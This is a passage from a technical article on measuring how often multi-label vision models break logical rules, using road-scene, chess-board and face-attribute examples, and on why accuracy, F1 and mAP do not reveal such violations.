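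The ratio depends on labels that the model may never use. ROAD has ten agent labels, and a guesser that tosses a coin for each label would leave out all ten only once in 1,024 tries. With those labels, the ratio for the agent rule rises from 2.4 to 614, even though the model's output doesn't change. Small differences between ratios also need careful interpretation. Saha and colleagues conclude that their chess models are more likely to break position rules than counting rules after this adjustment, but the ranges around the average ratios overlap (0.0052 ± 0.0025 for position rules and 0.0042 ± 0.0023 for counting rules).

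A comparison with chance is easier to interpret when every question has the same few possible answers. *Seeking in Space* includes pairs of questions that swap the viewpoint and the object the viewer faces, so the correct answers must be mirror images. Random answers would break this rule 75% of the time. VST-7B-RL, a model specialised in spatial questions, broke it 94.2% of the time, even when given the views it needed. A rate that far above chance suggests a systematic mistake, such as giving the same answer to both questions.

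### The Rule Violation Score

Delplanque and colleagues proposed the Rule Violation Score in June 2026. It has separate parts for hard rules and soft rules.

The score for a hard rule is the number of contradictions that the predictions cause. The overall hard score is the average over all hard rules, and users can give some rules more weight. If each of the 100 boxes counts as one prediction, the hard score is (60 + 10)/2 = 35. Because the score is a count, not a rate, it would double if the model made mistakes at the same rate on 200 boxes. Adding a third hard rule that no box breaks would lower the original score of 35 to 23.3. Users can therefore compare scores only between models that run on the same data with the same rules.

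The score for a soft rule is p/d, where p is the rate at which the model's predictions contradict the rule and d is the rate at which the dataset does. If 20% of the people crossing the road in a dataset do so away from a crossing, and 30% do in the model's predictions, the model's score for the rule "people cross at crossings" is 1.5. The overall soft score gives more weight to rules that apply more often.

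A score below 1 means that the model complies with the rule better than the dataset does, as Delplanque and colleagues note, but this is not always desirable. A model that never detects anyone crossing away from a crossing would score 0 on this rule and miss every such person. For a soft rule with real exceptions, a score near 1 is usually a better sign than a score near 0. The ratio can also become very large when exceptions are rare, because d is then close to zero.

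The team tested the score on models that fill in missing family relations, such as who someone's aunt is. Accuracy here is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is the average over all questions of 1 if the correct answer is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

| Model | MRR | Hard score | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL | 0.973 | 5.89 | 2.24 |
| CompGCN | 0.912 | 426 | 38.1 |
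| UniKER | 0.874 | 62.5 | 16.3 |

CompGCN, a neural network, ranks answers better than UniKER, which combines a neural network with rules, but CompGCN's hard score is almost seven times UniKER's. Choosing between them by MRR alone would mean picking the one with more contradictions. AnyBURL, which uses only rules, is best on all three measures, so accuracy and compliance do not have to conflict.

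CompGCN breaks rules more often than UniKER on average, but it follows some rules better. One rule is that if X is the brother of Y and Y is the sister of Z, then X is the brother of Z. In one run, CompGCN contradicted it in 1,160 of 4,626 cases (25%) and UniKER in 35 of 3,158 (1%). For a rule about aunts, CompGCN did better, with contradictions in 6 of 662 cases (0.9%), compared with 27 of 1,013 for UniKER (2.7%).

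This test did not use images either, and the score needs a change to work for multi-label vision. As published, it adds each predicted fact to the known facts separately and looks for a contradiction. Delplanque and colleagues acknowledge that this misses contradictions between two predictions. If a model labels a traffic-light box both "red" and "green", both facts are predictions, so the original method would check them separately and find nothing wrong. It would also ignore the empty boxes, which contain no predicted facts to add. The hard score of 35 above comes from treating a box's whole set of labels as one prediction.

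### Degrees of violation

Every measure so far starts from labels whose scores passed a threshold. Another option is to measure how strongly the scores themselves conflict with a rule.

Fuzzy logic does this by allowing statements to be partly true. A score of 0.8 for red means that "red" is true to degree 0.8, and "not red" to degree 0.2. There are several ways to define "and". For two scores a and b, Li and colleagues list three common ones:

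- the product version, a × b
- the Gödel version, the smaller of a and b
- the Łukasiewicz version, a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative

A light violates the colour rule to the degree that "red and green" is true of it.

| Red | Green | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | At a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.38 | breaks the rule |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.02 | breaks the rule |
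| 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.44 | satisfies the rule |

The second light has a Łukasiewicz violation of only 0.02, but both scores are just above the threshold, so the system labels it both red and green. The third has the largest product and Łukasiewicz violations, but its output is consistent. Thresholding turns 0.51 into a "yes" and 0.49 into a "no", so a tiny change in a score can create or remove a violation. Only the Gödel version agrees with the thresholded output for all three lights. It always will for an exclusion rule, because the Gödel violation is the smaller of the two scores, which is above the threshold exactly when both are.

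Implications behave similarly. In the product version, the degree to which "if shark, then fish" holds is the fish score divided by the shark score, or 1 if the fish score is higher. With scores of 0.51 for shark and 0.49 for fish, the rule holds to degree 0.96, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model predicts shark and not fish, which violates the rule.

The probability behind the semantic loss can also be used to grade violations. It is the chance that labels drawn at random from the scores satisfy the rules. For a single exclusion rule, the chance of a violation is a × b, as in the product version of fuzzy logic. In a hard violation both scores are above a threshold t, so this chance is more than t<sup>2</sup>. That is more than 25% at a threshold of 0.5, but it can be little more than 1% at a threshold of 0.1.

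The opposite can also happen, because small scores add up. Suppose ten agent labels exclude each other and a model gives each a score of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the model predicts none of them, so it breaks no exclusion rule. If we instead draw each label independently, using its score as the probability, there is a 26% chance of getting two or more agents and breaking a rule.

Graded measures are useful for training because a small change in the scores produces a small change in the penalty, but they are harder to interpret in an audit. Delplanque and colleagues point out that a semantic loss of 0.31 does not show whether the model complies well or badly compared with the data. A graded penalty can also be above zero for almost every example. In one of Li and colleagues' training runs, the penalty for asymmetric contradictions was positive for 97.6% of the unlabelled pairs during the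 first pass through the data, while ordinary BERT models trained on all the labelled data had global violation rates of about 20%.

Lowering a graded penalty does not reliably remove hard violations. Li and colleagues used penalties that nearly eliminated violations of the symmetry rule on their test pairs. But Giunchiglia and colleagues added fuzzy penalties for all 243 rules to the training of road-scene models and found no significant reduction in the number of predictions that broke a rule. An audit should therefore count violations in the labels that the system will output, and can also report graded measures.

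### What an audit should report

Every violation count depends on the threshold, the score a label needs to count as predicted. Raising the threshold removes labels. This can fix traffic lights labelled with two colours, but it can also leave more boxes without an agent label, which is itself a violation. The violation rate can therefore rise with the threshold, as it did in ROAD-R. An auditor should choose the threshold before seeing the violation counts, preferably the one the system will use in practice, and also report results for a range of others.

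The next item is a count for each rule. For the 100 boxes, a short report could look like this.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.5 |
| Boxes | 100, of which 60 are empty |
| Boxes that break any rule | 70 of 100 |
| Agent rule | 60 of 100 |
| Colour rule, all boxes | 10 of 100 |
| Colour rule, boxes marked red | 10 of 25 |
| Colour rule, boxes marked green | 10 of 15 |

A reader can compute almost every measure in this section from these numbers. The table also shows that most of the 70% comes from boxes without labels, which may need a different fix from the two-coloured lights. If the application ignores these boxes, the auditor could leave them out, and the violation rate would be 10 of 40, or 25%. Including them and leaving them out are both defensible if the auditor reports which was done.

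Per-rule counts also show which rules the data can test. Ascárate and colleagues argue that testing a system that detects rule violations means little unless the data contains enough cases that satisfy each rule and enough that break it. An audit of a model's own output has a similar limit. If a rule applied to three boxes and the model broke it in none of them, the report should give the result as "0 of 3" rather than "0%".

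The denominator of a violation rate needs care when a model can decline to answer. *Seeking in Space* checks a rule only if the model answered every question the rule links. Of the six proprietary models, GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest violation rate on mirrored questions (10.3%) when the models had to explore a scene by themselves, but it answered only 61% of the benchmark's answerable questions. When the researchers supplied the relevant views, the rate fell for the other five models and rose to 13.2% for Terra. Terra may have skipped the questions on which it would have contradicted itself, but with at most 53 pairs of questions, the change could also be due to chance.

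*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), which tests language models on office tasks, deals with this by listing the unanswered runs next to each violation rate. It acknowledges that leaving them out of the denominator favours models that refuse hard tasks. It also divides the answered runs into runs with a violation, correct runs, and runs that break no rule but fail the task. With the true labels assumed earlier, the same division of the 100 boxes gives 70 with a violation, 25 correct, and the 5 red lights that the model called green.

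A violation rate is an estimate, so it needs a margin of error. If the boxes are independent, 10 violations in 100 boxes give a 95% interval of about 5% to 17%, and 10 in 25 give about 23% to 59%. Conditional rates usually have wider intervals because they use fewer cases. In *Seeking in Space*, Claude Opus 5.5 broke the mirror rule in 8 of 53 pairs, an interval of about 8% to 27%. Even zero violations in 300 cases is compatible with a true rate of 1%. In the benchmark for office tasks, the four models with the lowest rates had violations in 22% to 24% of their runs, and its researchers do not rank them because the differences are too small.

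Boxes from the same video are not independent. The ten two-coloured lights could be one light in ten consecutive frames, in which case the model made a single mistake. An auditor can allow for this with a bootstrap that resamples whole videos instead of single boxes. The bootstrap recalculates the rate on many random resamples and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With only 22 videos, as in ROAD, this range may be much wider than it would be if the boxes were treated as independent.

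## Why accuracy does not show violations

If the true labels satisfy the rules, any prediction that breaks a rule has at least one wrong label, so a model with very few wrong labels cannot break rules very often. Label accuracy therefore limits how often a model can break rules, but this limit is usually too loose to be useful, and mAP provides no limit.

### Two limits on the violation rate

Let V be the violation rate and E the exact match. Let L be the number of labels and h the share of single label decisions that are wrong, so label accuracy is 1 − h. Every prediction that breaks a rule also fails to be exactly right, so

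V ≤ 1 − E

The second limit comes from counting wrong labels. In n predictions, the model makes n × L label decisions, and n × L × h of them are wrong. Each prediction that is not exactly right contains at least one of these wrong decisions, so there are at most n × L × h such predictions. Dividing by n gives

V ≤ 1 − E ≤ L × h

*Multi-label classification* (2020) uses the right-hand inequality in its proofs, with the names "subset loss" for 1 − E and "Hamming loss" for h.

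The first limit means that a model with 95% exact match breaks a rule in at most 5% of its predictions, whatever the rules are, as long as the true labels satisfy them. The second limit is useful only when label accuracy is extremely high. With 41 labels, a label accuracy of 99% still allows a violation rate of up to 41%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would require a label accuracy of at least 99.976%.

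Both limits need adjusting if the true labels break a rule on a share q of the images. A model that copies those labels exactly still violates the rule on those images, so the first limit becomes V ≤ 1 − E + q. In the original CelebA labels, q is less than 1% for the three contradictions that Wu and colleagues counted.

Contradictory labels also give developers less reason to care about consistency. A prediction that satisfies the rules cannot fully match labels that break them. Wu and colleagues warn that teaching a model the rules might therefore not raise its measured accuracy, and could lower it. They suggest this is one reason research on face attributes has paid so little attention to consistency.

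### The same accuracy with 0% or 100% violations

Two models can have the same label accuracy and opposite violation rates. The 41 labels of ROAD-R, which *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists in full, are enough to build an example. Suppose each of 1,000 boxes shows a bus with four true labels: bus, move away, indicating left and outgoing lane. Two models each make one mistake per box:

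- Model A misses "indicating left". The other three labels describe an ordinary bus that is not indicating, so they break no rule.
- Model B finds all four labels but adds "motorbike", which breaks the rule that a motorbike cannot be a bus.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Exact match | 0% | 0% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Violation rate | 0% | 100% |

Both models get 40 of 41 label decisions right in every box. The second limit is 41 × 1/41, or 100%, so it allows both outcomes. F1 is higher for the model whose labels contradict each other in every box, because an extra label lowers F1 slightly less than a missing one in this case.

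Models A and B make mistakes on different labels, so scoring each label separately would at least show that they differ. But two models can have identical results on every label and still differ in how often they predict contradictory labels. Suppose 100 boxes all show red traffic lights.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Red only (correct) | 90 boxes | 80 boxes |
| Green only | 10 boxes | none |
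| Red and green | none | 10 boxes |
| Neither colour | none | 10 boxes |
| "Red" correctly predicted | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| "Green" wrongly predicted | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Exact match | 90% | 80% |
| Boxes both red and green | 0% | 10% |

Each model misses "red" ten times and wrongly adds "green" ten times. Model C makes both mistakes in the same boxes, and Model D makes them in different boxes. Both models have the same precision, recall and accuracy for each label, so any average of these scores over the labels is also the same. Only a measure that scores all of a box's labels together can distinguish the models. Exact match is one such measure, but it does not show that the difference involves a contradiction.

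### Credit for absent labels

A model can get high label accuracy by predicting that few or no attributes are present. Wu and colleagues calculate that answering "no" to all 40 attributes scores 76.87% on the original CelebA test labels. The score is this high because an average face has about nine of the 40 attributes.

The violation rate of this output depends on the rule set, as it does for empty road-scene predictions. With the same accuracy, the rate would be 100% under CelebA-logic's rule "male, or no beard" and 0% under exclusion rules alone.

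Wu and colleagues remove the advantage of answering "no" by computing accuracy separately for attributes that are present and attributes that are absent, then averaging the two. A model that always answers "no" gets 0% on the present attributes and 100% on the absent ones, so it scores 50%.

This is a better measure of whether a model recognises anything, but it still scores each label separately. If we pool the label decisions in the bus example, Model A finds three of the four true labels and correctly rejects all 37 others, for a score of 87.5%. Model B finds all four and correctly rejects 36 of 37, for a score of 98.6%. Model B scores higher even though it also labels every bus a motorbike.

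For this reason, Wu and colleagues also report accuracy with every inconsistent prediction counted as wrong. This measure is similar to sane F1, which also gives an inconsistent prediction no credit for its correct labels.

### Small errors in long outputs

A low error rate per label can still make many predictions wrong when each prediction has many parts. Saha and colleagues give the example of a program that reads 16-digit card numbers. If it misreads 1% of digits and the mistakes are independent, it reads the whole number correctly with probability 0.99<sup>16</sup>, or 85.1%, so 14.9% of payments fail.

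The last digit of a card number must match a checksum that the issuer calculates from the other digits, and the standard formula detects any single wrong digit. About 93% of the misread numbers in this example have exactly one wrong digit, so at least that share break this rule. The violation rate here is therefore almost as high as the share of wrong predictions. The rules for road scenes and faces are much weaker, since many wrong label sets satisfy them.

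A chess board has 64 squares, each of which is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece. *Determining Chess Game State From an Image* (Wölflein and Arandjelović, 2021) describes a system that locates the board, finds the occupied squares and then classifies the pieces. In *End-to-End Chess Recognition* (2023), Masouris and van Gemert instead trained one network to read all the squares directly from the image. They tested it on the rendered images from the earlier study and on 2,129 photographs of a real board.

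| System and test images | Squares correct | Boards exactly right | Expected if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wölflein and Arandjelović, rendered | 99.77% | 93.86% | 86% |
| Masouris and van Gemert, rendered | 98.14% | 39.76% | 30% |
| Masouris and van Gemert, photographs | 94.69% | 15.26% | 3% |

On the rendered images, the two systems differ by less than two percentage points in square accuracy but by 54 points in exact match. A reader who saw only the square accuracies could easily conclude that the systems were almost equally good.

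The last column is the square accuracy raised to the power of 64. The actual share of boards that are exactly right is higher because mistakes tend to occur together. In Wölflein and Arandjelović's test of 342 rendered boards, 20 boards had one wrong square each and another had about 30. The system failed to locate the board's corners in one image, presumably that one. That board accounts for more than half of all the wrong squares but only one of the 21 wrong boards. We therefore cannot work out from square accuracy how many boards are wrong, or how many could break a rule.

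### Why mAP does not register contradictions

Average precision uses the confidence scores only to rank a model's detections for one label, as *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* (2017) explains. If we change all the scores for one label without changing their order, the average precision for that label stays the same, and so does mAP.

Suppose a model scores four traffic lights for red and green.

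| Light | True colour | Red score | Green score | Rescaled green score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 2 | red | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 3 | green | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 4 | green | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With the original scores and a threshold of 0.5, every prediction is correct. Both red lights rank above both green lights for "red", and both green lights rank above both red lights for "green", so mAP is 1, the highest possible value.

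The last column halves each green score and adds 0.5. The order of the scores is the same, so mAP is still 1. But all four green scores are now above the threshold, so the model labels lights 1 and 2 both red and green. The violation rate for the colour rule rises from 0% to 50%. If we rescale the red scores in the same way, the model gives all four lights both colours. The violation rate is then 100%, and mAP is still 1.

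Label accuracy does fall in this example, from 100% to 75% and then to 50%, because it uses the labels that pass the threshold. For video, f-mAP has the same limitation as mAP because it also depends on rankings.

A perfect mAP on these four lights means that each colour has a threshold that separates lights of that colour from the others. Using those thresholds would give correct labels without contradictions. For the rescaled green scores, any threshold between 0.65 and 0.90 works. But mAP does not show whether the system uses such a threshold. When mAP is below 1, there may be no set of thresholds that avoids every mistake.

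Standard evaluation software scores labels independently, with one exception. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2021) reports that evaluation programs limit the total number of detections per image across all categories. Raising the scores for one category can therefore push out detections of another, which changes mAP. The paper describes this as an unintended side effect of the limit.

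Its alternative, AP<sup>Pool</sup>, ranks the detections of all categories together. It is sensitive to one category's scores being too high compared with another's, but it does not measure whether two labels contradict each other. In the traffic light example, it would stay at 1 after both changes, because every correct colour still scores higher than every incorrect one.

Saha and colleagues leave mAP out of their chess study. They want to test the finished board that another program would receive, so they treat the step that turns scores into labels as part of the model.

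### The VALUE chess study

Saha and colleagues measure exact match, F1 and rule violations on the same predictions, using a dataset they built called VALUE. They rendered positions from online games on the chess site Lichess with 3D software, using 200,000 images for training and validation and 19,967 for testing. The camera always points at the centre of the board from the same distance, but its angle varies, and pieces often hide each other. The A1 corner is always nearest to the camera, so the model does not have to work out the board's orientation.

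The team chose chess because its rules are known and a program can check them quickly. They also had an automated system in mind, such as a chess-playing robot. A person who sees two white kings on a diagram can correct the mistake, but a robot might pass the position straight to its chess program.

There are eight rules, which apply to each colour. Five are counting rules:

- There is exactly one king.
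- There are at most 16 pieces in total.
- There are at most eight pawns.
- With all eight pawns on the board, there are at most one queen, two rooks, two bishops and two knights.
- With fewer pawns, the number of extra pieces cannot exceed the number of missing pawns.

Three are position rules:

- The two kings are not on neighbouring squares.
- No pawn is on the first or last row.
- If a player has all eight pawns and two bishops, the bishops are on squares of different colours.

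The rules allow for promotion, so all eight are hard. They exclude most of the roughly 10<sup>71</sup> ways to fill 64 squares. The limit on the number of pieces by itself leaves fewer than 10<sup>55</sup>, according to the team.

A board can satisfy all eight rules and still be impossible in a real game. Saha's doctoral dissertation, *Domain Obedient Deep Learning* (2025), lists some rules that the team left out. One is that if every pawn is still on its starting square, only knights can have moved beyond the first two rows. The team wanted rules that resemble those of other vision tasks, take little computation to check and apply often enough for a model to learn them from images. A complete check would have to determine whether any sequence of legal moves leads to the position, which takes too much computation.

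*Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses similar rules for a different problem, flagging impossible boards in generated chess images.

The team tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced each network's last layer with one that chooses among 13 options for each of the 64 squares, then trained the whole network for two passes through the chess images. Each square gets exactly one answer, so a model cannot put a king and a queen on the same square. Except for a pawn on the first or last row, every violation involves several squares or the whole board.

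| Model | Exact match | Violation rate | F1 | Sane F1 | Wrong boards that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-tiny | 80.3% | 5.2% | 0.984 | 0.938 | 26% |
| ResNet101 | 60.4% | 11.1% | 0.966 | 0.869 | 28% |
| ResNet50 | 56.3% | 12.8% | 0.959 | 0.849 | 29% |
| ViT-L/32 | 32.2% | 24.0% | 0.907 | 0.711 | 35% |
| VGG-16 | 26.3% | 28.7% | 0.880 | 0.656 | 39% |
| ViT-B/16 | 25.9% | 30.8% | 0.875 | 0.635 | 42% |

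The last column is the violation rate divided by the share of boards that are not exactly right. For Swin-tiny, this is 5.2/19.7.

F1 gives little idea of how often a model breaks a rule. ViT-B/16 has an F1 of 0.875, but almost a third of the boards it predicts break a rule. The difference between F1 and sane F1 in the table is the contribution of these rule-breaking boards. Dividing it by the violation rate gives their average F1, which is about 0.78 for ViT-B/16 and 0.88 for Swin-tiny. Most of the pieces on these boards are correct, so they lower the overall average only slightly.

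One extra piece on a board with all 32 pieces lowers that board's F1 by only 1/65. A model that added one piece to every such board would have an F1 of 0.985, slightly higher than Swin-tiny's, but would get every board wrong.

Accuracy is still informative in this table. As exact match rises from 25.9% to 80.3%, the violation rate falls at every step. Exact match also puts an upper bound of 19.7% on the violation rate of Swin-tiny, the best model. F1 ranks the six models in the same order, so choosing the model with the highest F1 would also have given the lowest violation rate. However, F1 would not have shown that this rate was 5.2%, or that the worst model's rate was six times as high.

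This order may not hold for other models, since the team trained all six the same way on the same images. In the bus example, models A and B have the same exact match score but violation rates of 0% and 100%. A larger model is not necessarily more consistent. ViT-L/32 has about ten times as many parameters as Swin-tiny and almost five times its violation rate. Saha and colleagues suggest that Swin-tiny may do better because it processes the image at several scales, but they did not test this.

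Saha's dissertation reports the same results for the same six models, so the table does not show how newer models would do. Saha also calls the results comparable to those of systems designed for chess, which had exact match scores of about 15% and 7%. Those systems were scored on Masouris and van Gemert's photographs, which are much harder than rendered images. Wölflein and Arandjelović's system got 93.86% of boards exactly right on its own rendered images, more than any model in the table.

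### How many wrong boards break a rule

Between 58% and 74% of the wrong boards in the VALUE study satisfy all eight rules. If the model reads a bishop as a knight, for example, the position is usually still possible once a few pieces are off the board. A model could even read the whole board rotated by 180 degrees, with almost every piece in the wrong place, and break none of the rules. The rotation does not change the number of pieces, the distance between the kings or the colours of the bishops' squares, and it keeps pawns off the first and last rows.

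The share of wrong boards that break a rule falls as the models improve, from 42% for ViT-B/16 to 26% for Swin-tiny. A likely reason is that better models make fewer mistakes on each wrong board, so there are fewer chances to break a rule. If so, a falling violation rate makes progress look greater than it is. Swin-tiny has about a sixth as many violations as ViT-B/16, but more than a quarter as many wrong boards.

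Wölflein and Arandjelović checked the same thing for their system, which warns the user to take another picture if the predicted position is illegal. Only one of the 21 wrong boards in the rendered test set was illegal, so a person would have to find the other 20 by looking. This fits the trend in the VALUE results, since the system was more accurate than any of the six models. The estimate is rough, though, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 24%.

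On photographs of a real chess set, the same system misread three of 27 boards, and all three misreadings were illegal positions. The small number of boards or the positions themselves may explain the difference. The photographs show one game after each move, and after 27 moves, counting both players' moves, most of the pieces are often still on the board. When all the pieces are present, reading a bishop as a knight gives the player three knights and eight pawns, which is impossible. Later in the game, the same mistake may break no rule. The share of errors that a rule set can detect therefore depends on the images as well as the model.

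### Which rules the models broke

Counting rules accounted for the vast majority of violations in the VALUE study, partly because they are easier to break by chance. After the adjustment for random guessing, the gap between the averages for position rules and counting rules was less than half the spread around either average, so it is weak evidence that position rules are harder.

The differences between individual rules were clearer. After the same adjustment, the models often broke the rules about having exactly one king, having at most eight pawns and keeping the kings apart, as well as the two rules that apply when a player has all eight pawns. They rarely exceeded the total of 16 pieces or gave a player more extra pieces than missing pawns. No model put a pawn on the first or last row.

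The last result surprised the team, but it may have a simple explanation. The networks have separate outputs for each square, and no training image shows a pawn on the first or last row. A network can therefore learn never to output "pawn" for those squares without learning anything about how pawns move. Masouris and van Gemert describe the same behaviour as a weakness of their own network, which cannot recognise a piece on a square where that piece never appeared in training.

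The king rule is different because it applies to the whole board rather than to any single square. A white king can stand on any square, so the model's 64 answers must together include exactly one. A single mistake, such as missing the king or reading a queen as a second king, can break the rule. By contrast, if a player has ten pieces left, the model can add six that aren't there without breaking the 16-piece limit.

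Saha and colleagues leave open whether the better models learned any of the rules or only recognise pieces more accurately. The comparison with random guessing cannot settle this, because random guesses ignore the image. A model that recognises most pieces will break far fewer rules than random guessing does, even if it has learned none of them. A better comparison would start from the true boards and add random mistakes at the model's error rate for each kind of piece. If the model broke a rule less often than these altered boards did, that would be some evidence that it had learned the rule.

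## Exclusive and required labels in road scenes

The six video models that Giunchiglia and colleagues tested on ROAD-R broke rules far more often than the chess models in the VALUE study. However, many of the video models' violations may come from boxes they gave no label.

### The audit

All six models use the same detector, 3D-RetinaNet, but differ in the network that extracts features from the video. C2D pools image features over time, and I3D extends image filters into the time dimension. RCN, RCLSTM and RCGRU carry information from one frame to the next, and SlowFast processes the video at two frame rates. Each model reads eight frames at a time.

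The detector works in four steps:

1. It lays tens of thousands of predefined boxes, called anchors, over each frame.
2. For each anchor, it outputs a corrected position and a score for each of the 41 labels.
3. It deletes boxes with very low scores. Where several boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the most confident one.
4. It predicts the labels that score above the threshold.

The network computes the 41 scores separately because a box can have several labels. This design allows red and green to both score highly for the same box.

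The team counted violations at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, using the violation rate, the mean number of violations per prediction and the share of rules broken at least once. The violation rate was above 90% at every threshold, with the lowest rate at 0.1, and it reached 99% at 0.9. Most predictions broke roughly two rules. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia and colleagues give a slightly lower minimum of 89% for the same experiment.

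At a threshold of 0.5, every model labelled at least one traffic light both red and green. Every model also labelled something as both a pedestrian and a cyclist, and placed something on both the left and the right pavement. The team shows an example of each mistake for each model, which proves that the mistakes occur but does not establish how often.

Higher accuracy did not reliably go with fewer violations. RCGRU had a higher f-mAP than C2D, both when a predicted box had to overlap a true box by at least 50% (30.78 compared with 27.57) and when the required overlap was 75% (15.98 compared with 12.66). Overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Yet RCGRU also had a higher violation rate than C2D and more violations per prediction.

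### Boxes without labels

A box with no label above the threshold breaks only ROAD-R's two exhaustiveness rules, which are the agent rule and the rule that every agent except a traffic light has a location. Written as a clause, the location rule requires at least one of the twelve location labels or two traffic light labels, so a box with none of these breaks it. The team reports two violations per prediction at a threshold of 1.0, where no label can pass, which confirms the count.

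Boxes with some labels can also break rules because others are missing. The published formulas give these counts:

| Predicted labels | Rules broken | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | no agent, no location |
| car | 2 | no action, no location |
| car, move away | 1 | no location |
| move away | 3 | no agent, no location, and "move away" requires a road user |
| traffic light, red, green | 1 | two colours |
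| car, bus, move away, outgoing lane | 1 | two agents |

The last two rows are contradictions, and each breaks only one rule. The average of roughly two violations per prediction is what we would expect if most predictions were empty or nearly empty.

The rise in the violation rate as the threshold goes from 0.1 to 0.9 also fits this explanation. A higher threshold can remove a label that a rule requires, but it cannot create a contradiction between two predicted labels, so the increase must come from missing labels. For example, suppose a model scores a box at 0.95 for "car", 0.92 for "move away" and 0.70 for "outgoing lane". The prediction is admissible at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.9 it breaks a rule because it no longer has a location label.

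A detector may well output many empty boxes. Researchers usually keep boxes with very low scores when they compute f-mAP, because a correct low-scoring box can raise f-mAP while a wrong one barely lowers it. If the team counted violations on the same boxes, many of them would have had no label at any of the nine thresholds.

A prediction with no labels can violate the agent rule and still be correct. ROAD's annotators drew boxes only around road users and traffic lights, so every box they drew has an agent. A detector can also output a box around a wall or a patch of sky, and the correct prediction for that box is no labels. The agent rule held for every labelled box in the team's test, but the test included no background boxes.

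The conclusion that most of the violations are missing labels is an inference, because Giunchiglia and colleagues do not give a count for each rule or state whether they included empty boxes. The instructions they published with their code explain how to train the models, compute f-mAP and correct predictions, but not how to count violations.

If the count included empty boxes, the comparison between RCGRU and C2D is also weaker evidence. RCGRU may have a higher violation rate because it outputs more low-scoring boxes, or because it gives background boxes lower scores, which would be an improvement. The published averages cannot show which model predicts contradictory labels more often.

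### A rerun without the empty boxes

In his master's thesis, *Combining Deep Learning and Logical Constraints on ROAD-R*, Packo (2024) repeated part of the experiment and counted only boxes with at least one label. He trained RCGRU with almost the same settings. The labels for the four original test videos were not public, so he trained on 15 of the other 18 videos and tested on the remaining three.

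The violation rate in this test was lowest at thresholds of about 0.3 to 0.4 and higher on both sides, within a range of roughly 40% to 90%, rather than rising steadily with the threshold as it had in the original count. Packo explains that a low threshold lets through labels that exclude each other, while a high threshold removes labels that the rules require. He suggests that the original count rose steadily because it included the empty boxes, but he could not check this without the code for the count.

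A simple calculation shows how much empty boxes can matter. Let e be the share of boxes that are empty and v the violation rate among the others. Every empty box breaks a rule, so the overall violation rate is

e + (1 − e) × v

If every empty box and half of the labelled boxes break a rule, an overall violation rate of 95% means that 90% of all boxes are empty. The same model then has a violation rate of 95% if the auditor counts all boxes, or 50% if the auditor counts only the labelled ones.

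Even with the empty boxes left out and the best thresholds used, roughly 40% of the labelled boxes in Packo's test broke a rule. Some of these violations are still cases of a missing label, such as a car without a location. Packo noticed that the model broke some rules more often than others, but he does not give separate figures for each rule. The share of boxes with a real contradiction, such as two colours or two agents, is therefore unknown for both experiments.

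Missing labels can also matter in practice. In one of Packo's images, the model detected a pedestrian but predicted only "move away", because "pedestrian" scored 0.48, below the 0.5 threshold. A car that relied on this output would have information that something was moving, but not that it was a person.

### Penalising violations during training

Giunchiglia and colleagues first tried to reduce violations by changing the training. They added a penalty to the loss:

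penalty = α × Σ<sub>i</sub> (1 − t<sub>i</sub>)

Here t<sub>i</sub> is the degree to which the scores satisfy rule i in fuzzy logic, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The team tried the product, Gödel and Łukasiewicz versions of fuzzy logic, each with α at 1, 10 and 100.

The penalty often raised f-mAP, and with the Łukasiewicz version, RCGRU's score rose from 30.78 to 31.78. But none of the versions significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. Packo found the same with the Łukasiewicz version. At almost every threshold, his model without a penalty had a lower violation rate than the three models with one.

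The fuzzy penalty can be zero for a box that breaks rules after thresholding, which may be part of the reason. In the Łukasiewicz version, the degree to which "A or B" is true is the sum of the two scores, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a model gives all 41 labels a score of 0.1. The ten agent scores add up to 1, so the agent rule counts as fully satisfied, as do the other 242 rules, and the penalty is zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, the box has no labels and breaks two rules.

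The penalty may also conflict with the ordinary loss. For a box that shows only background, the ordinary loss pushes all the label scores towards zero, but the agent rule pushes at least one agent score up if the penalty also applies to that box. A larger α strengthens this conflict, and the best f-mAP scores never came from the largest α. Neither explanation has direct experimental support, because the published results do not separate background boxes from boxes around real objects.

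### Correcting the predictions

The team's other approach corrects the model's output without changing the model. For each inadmissible prediction, a program finds the set of label flips with the lowest total penalty that makes the result satisfy every rule. Flipping a label means adding it if the model left it out, or removing it if the model predicted it.

This is a maximum-satisfiability problem. The program receives two kinds of clauses:

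- The 243 rules are hard clauses, which the solution must satisfy.
- The model's 41 label decisions are soft clauses, and each has a cost for changing it.

The solver returns the solution with the lowest total penalty. No known algorithm solves every problem of this kind quickly, but the solver took at most a few milliseconds on ROAD-R. The program then moves the score of each flipped label to 0.001 above or below the threshold.

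The costs determine which labels the solver changes. The team tried three versions:

- Every label costs 1, so the solver flips as few labels as possible.
- Each label costs its average precision, so the solver prefers to flip labels that the model usually gets wrong.
- Each label costs its average precision times the model's confidence in that decision. The confidence is the score for a predicted label, and 1 minus the score for any other.

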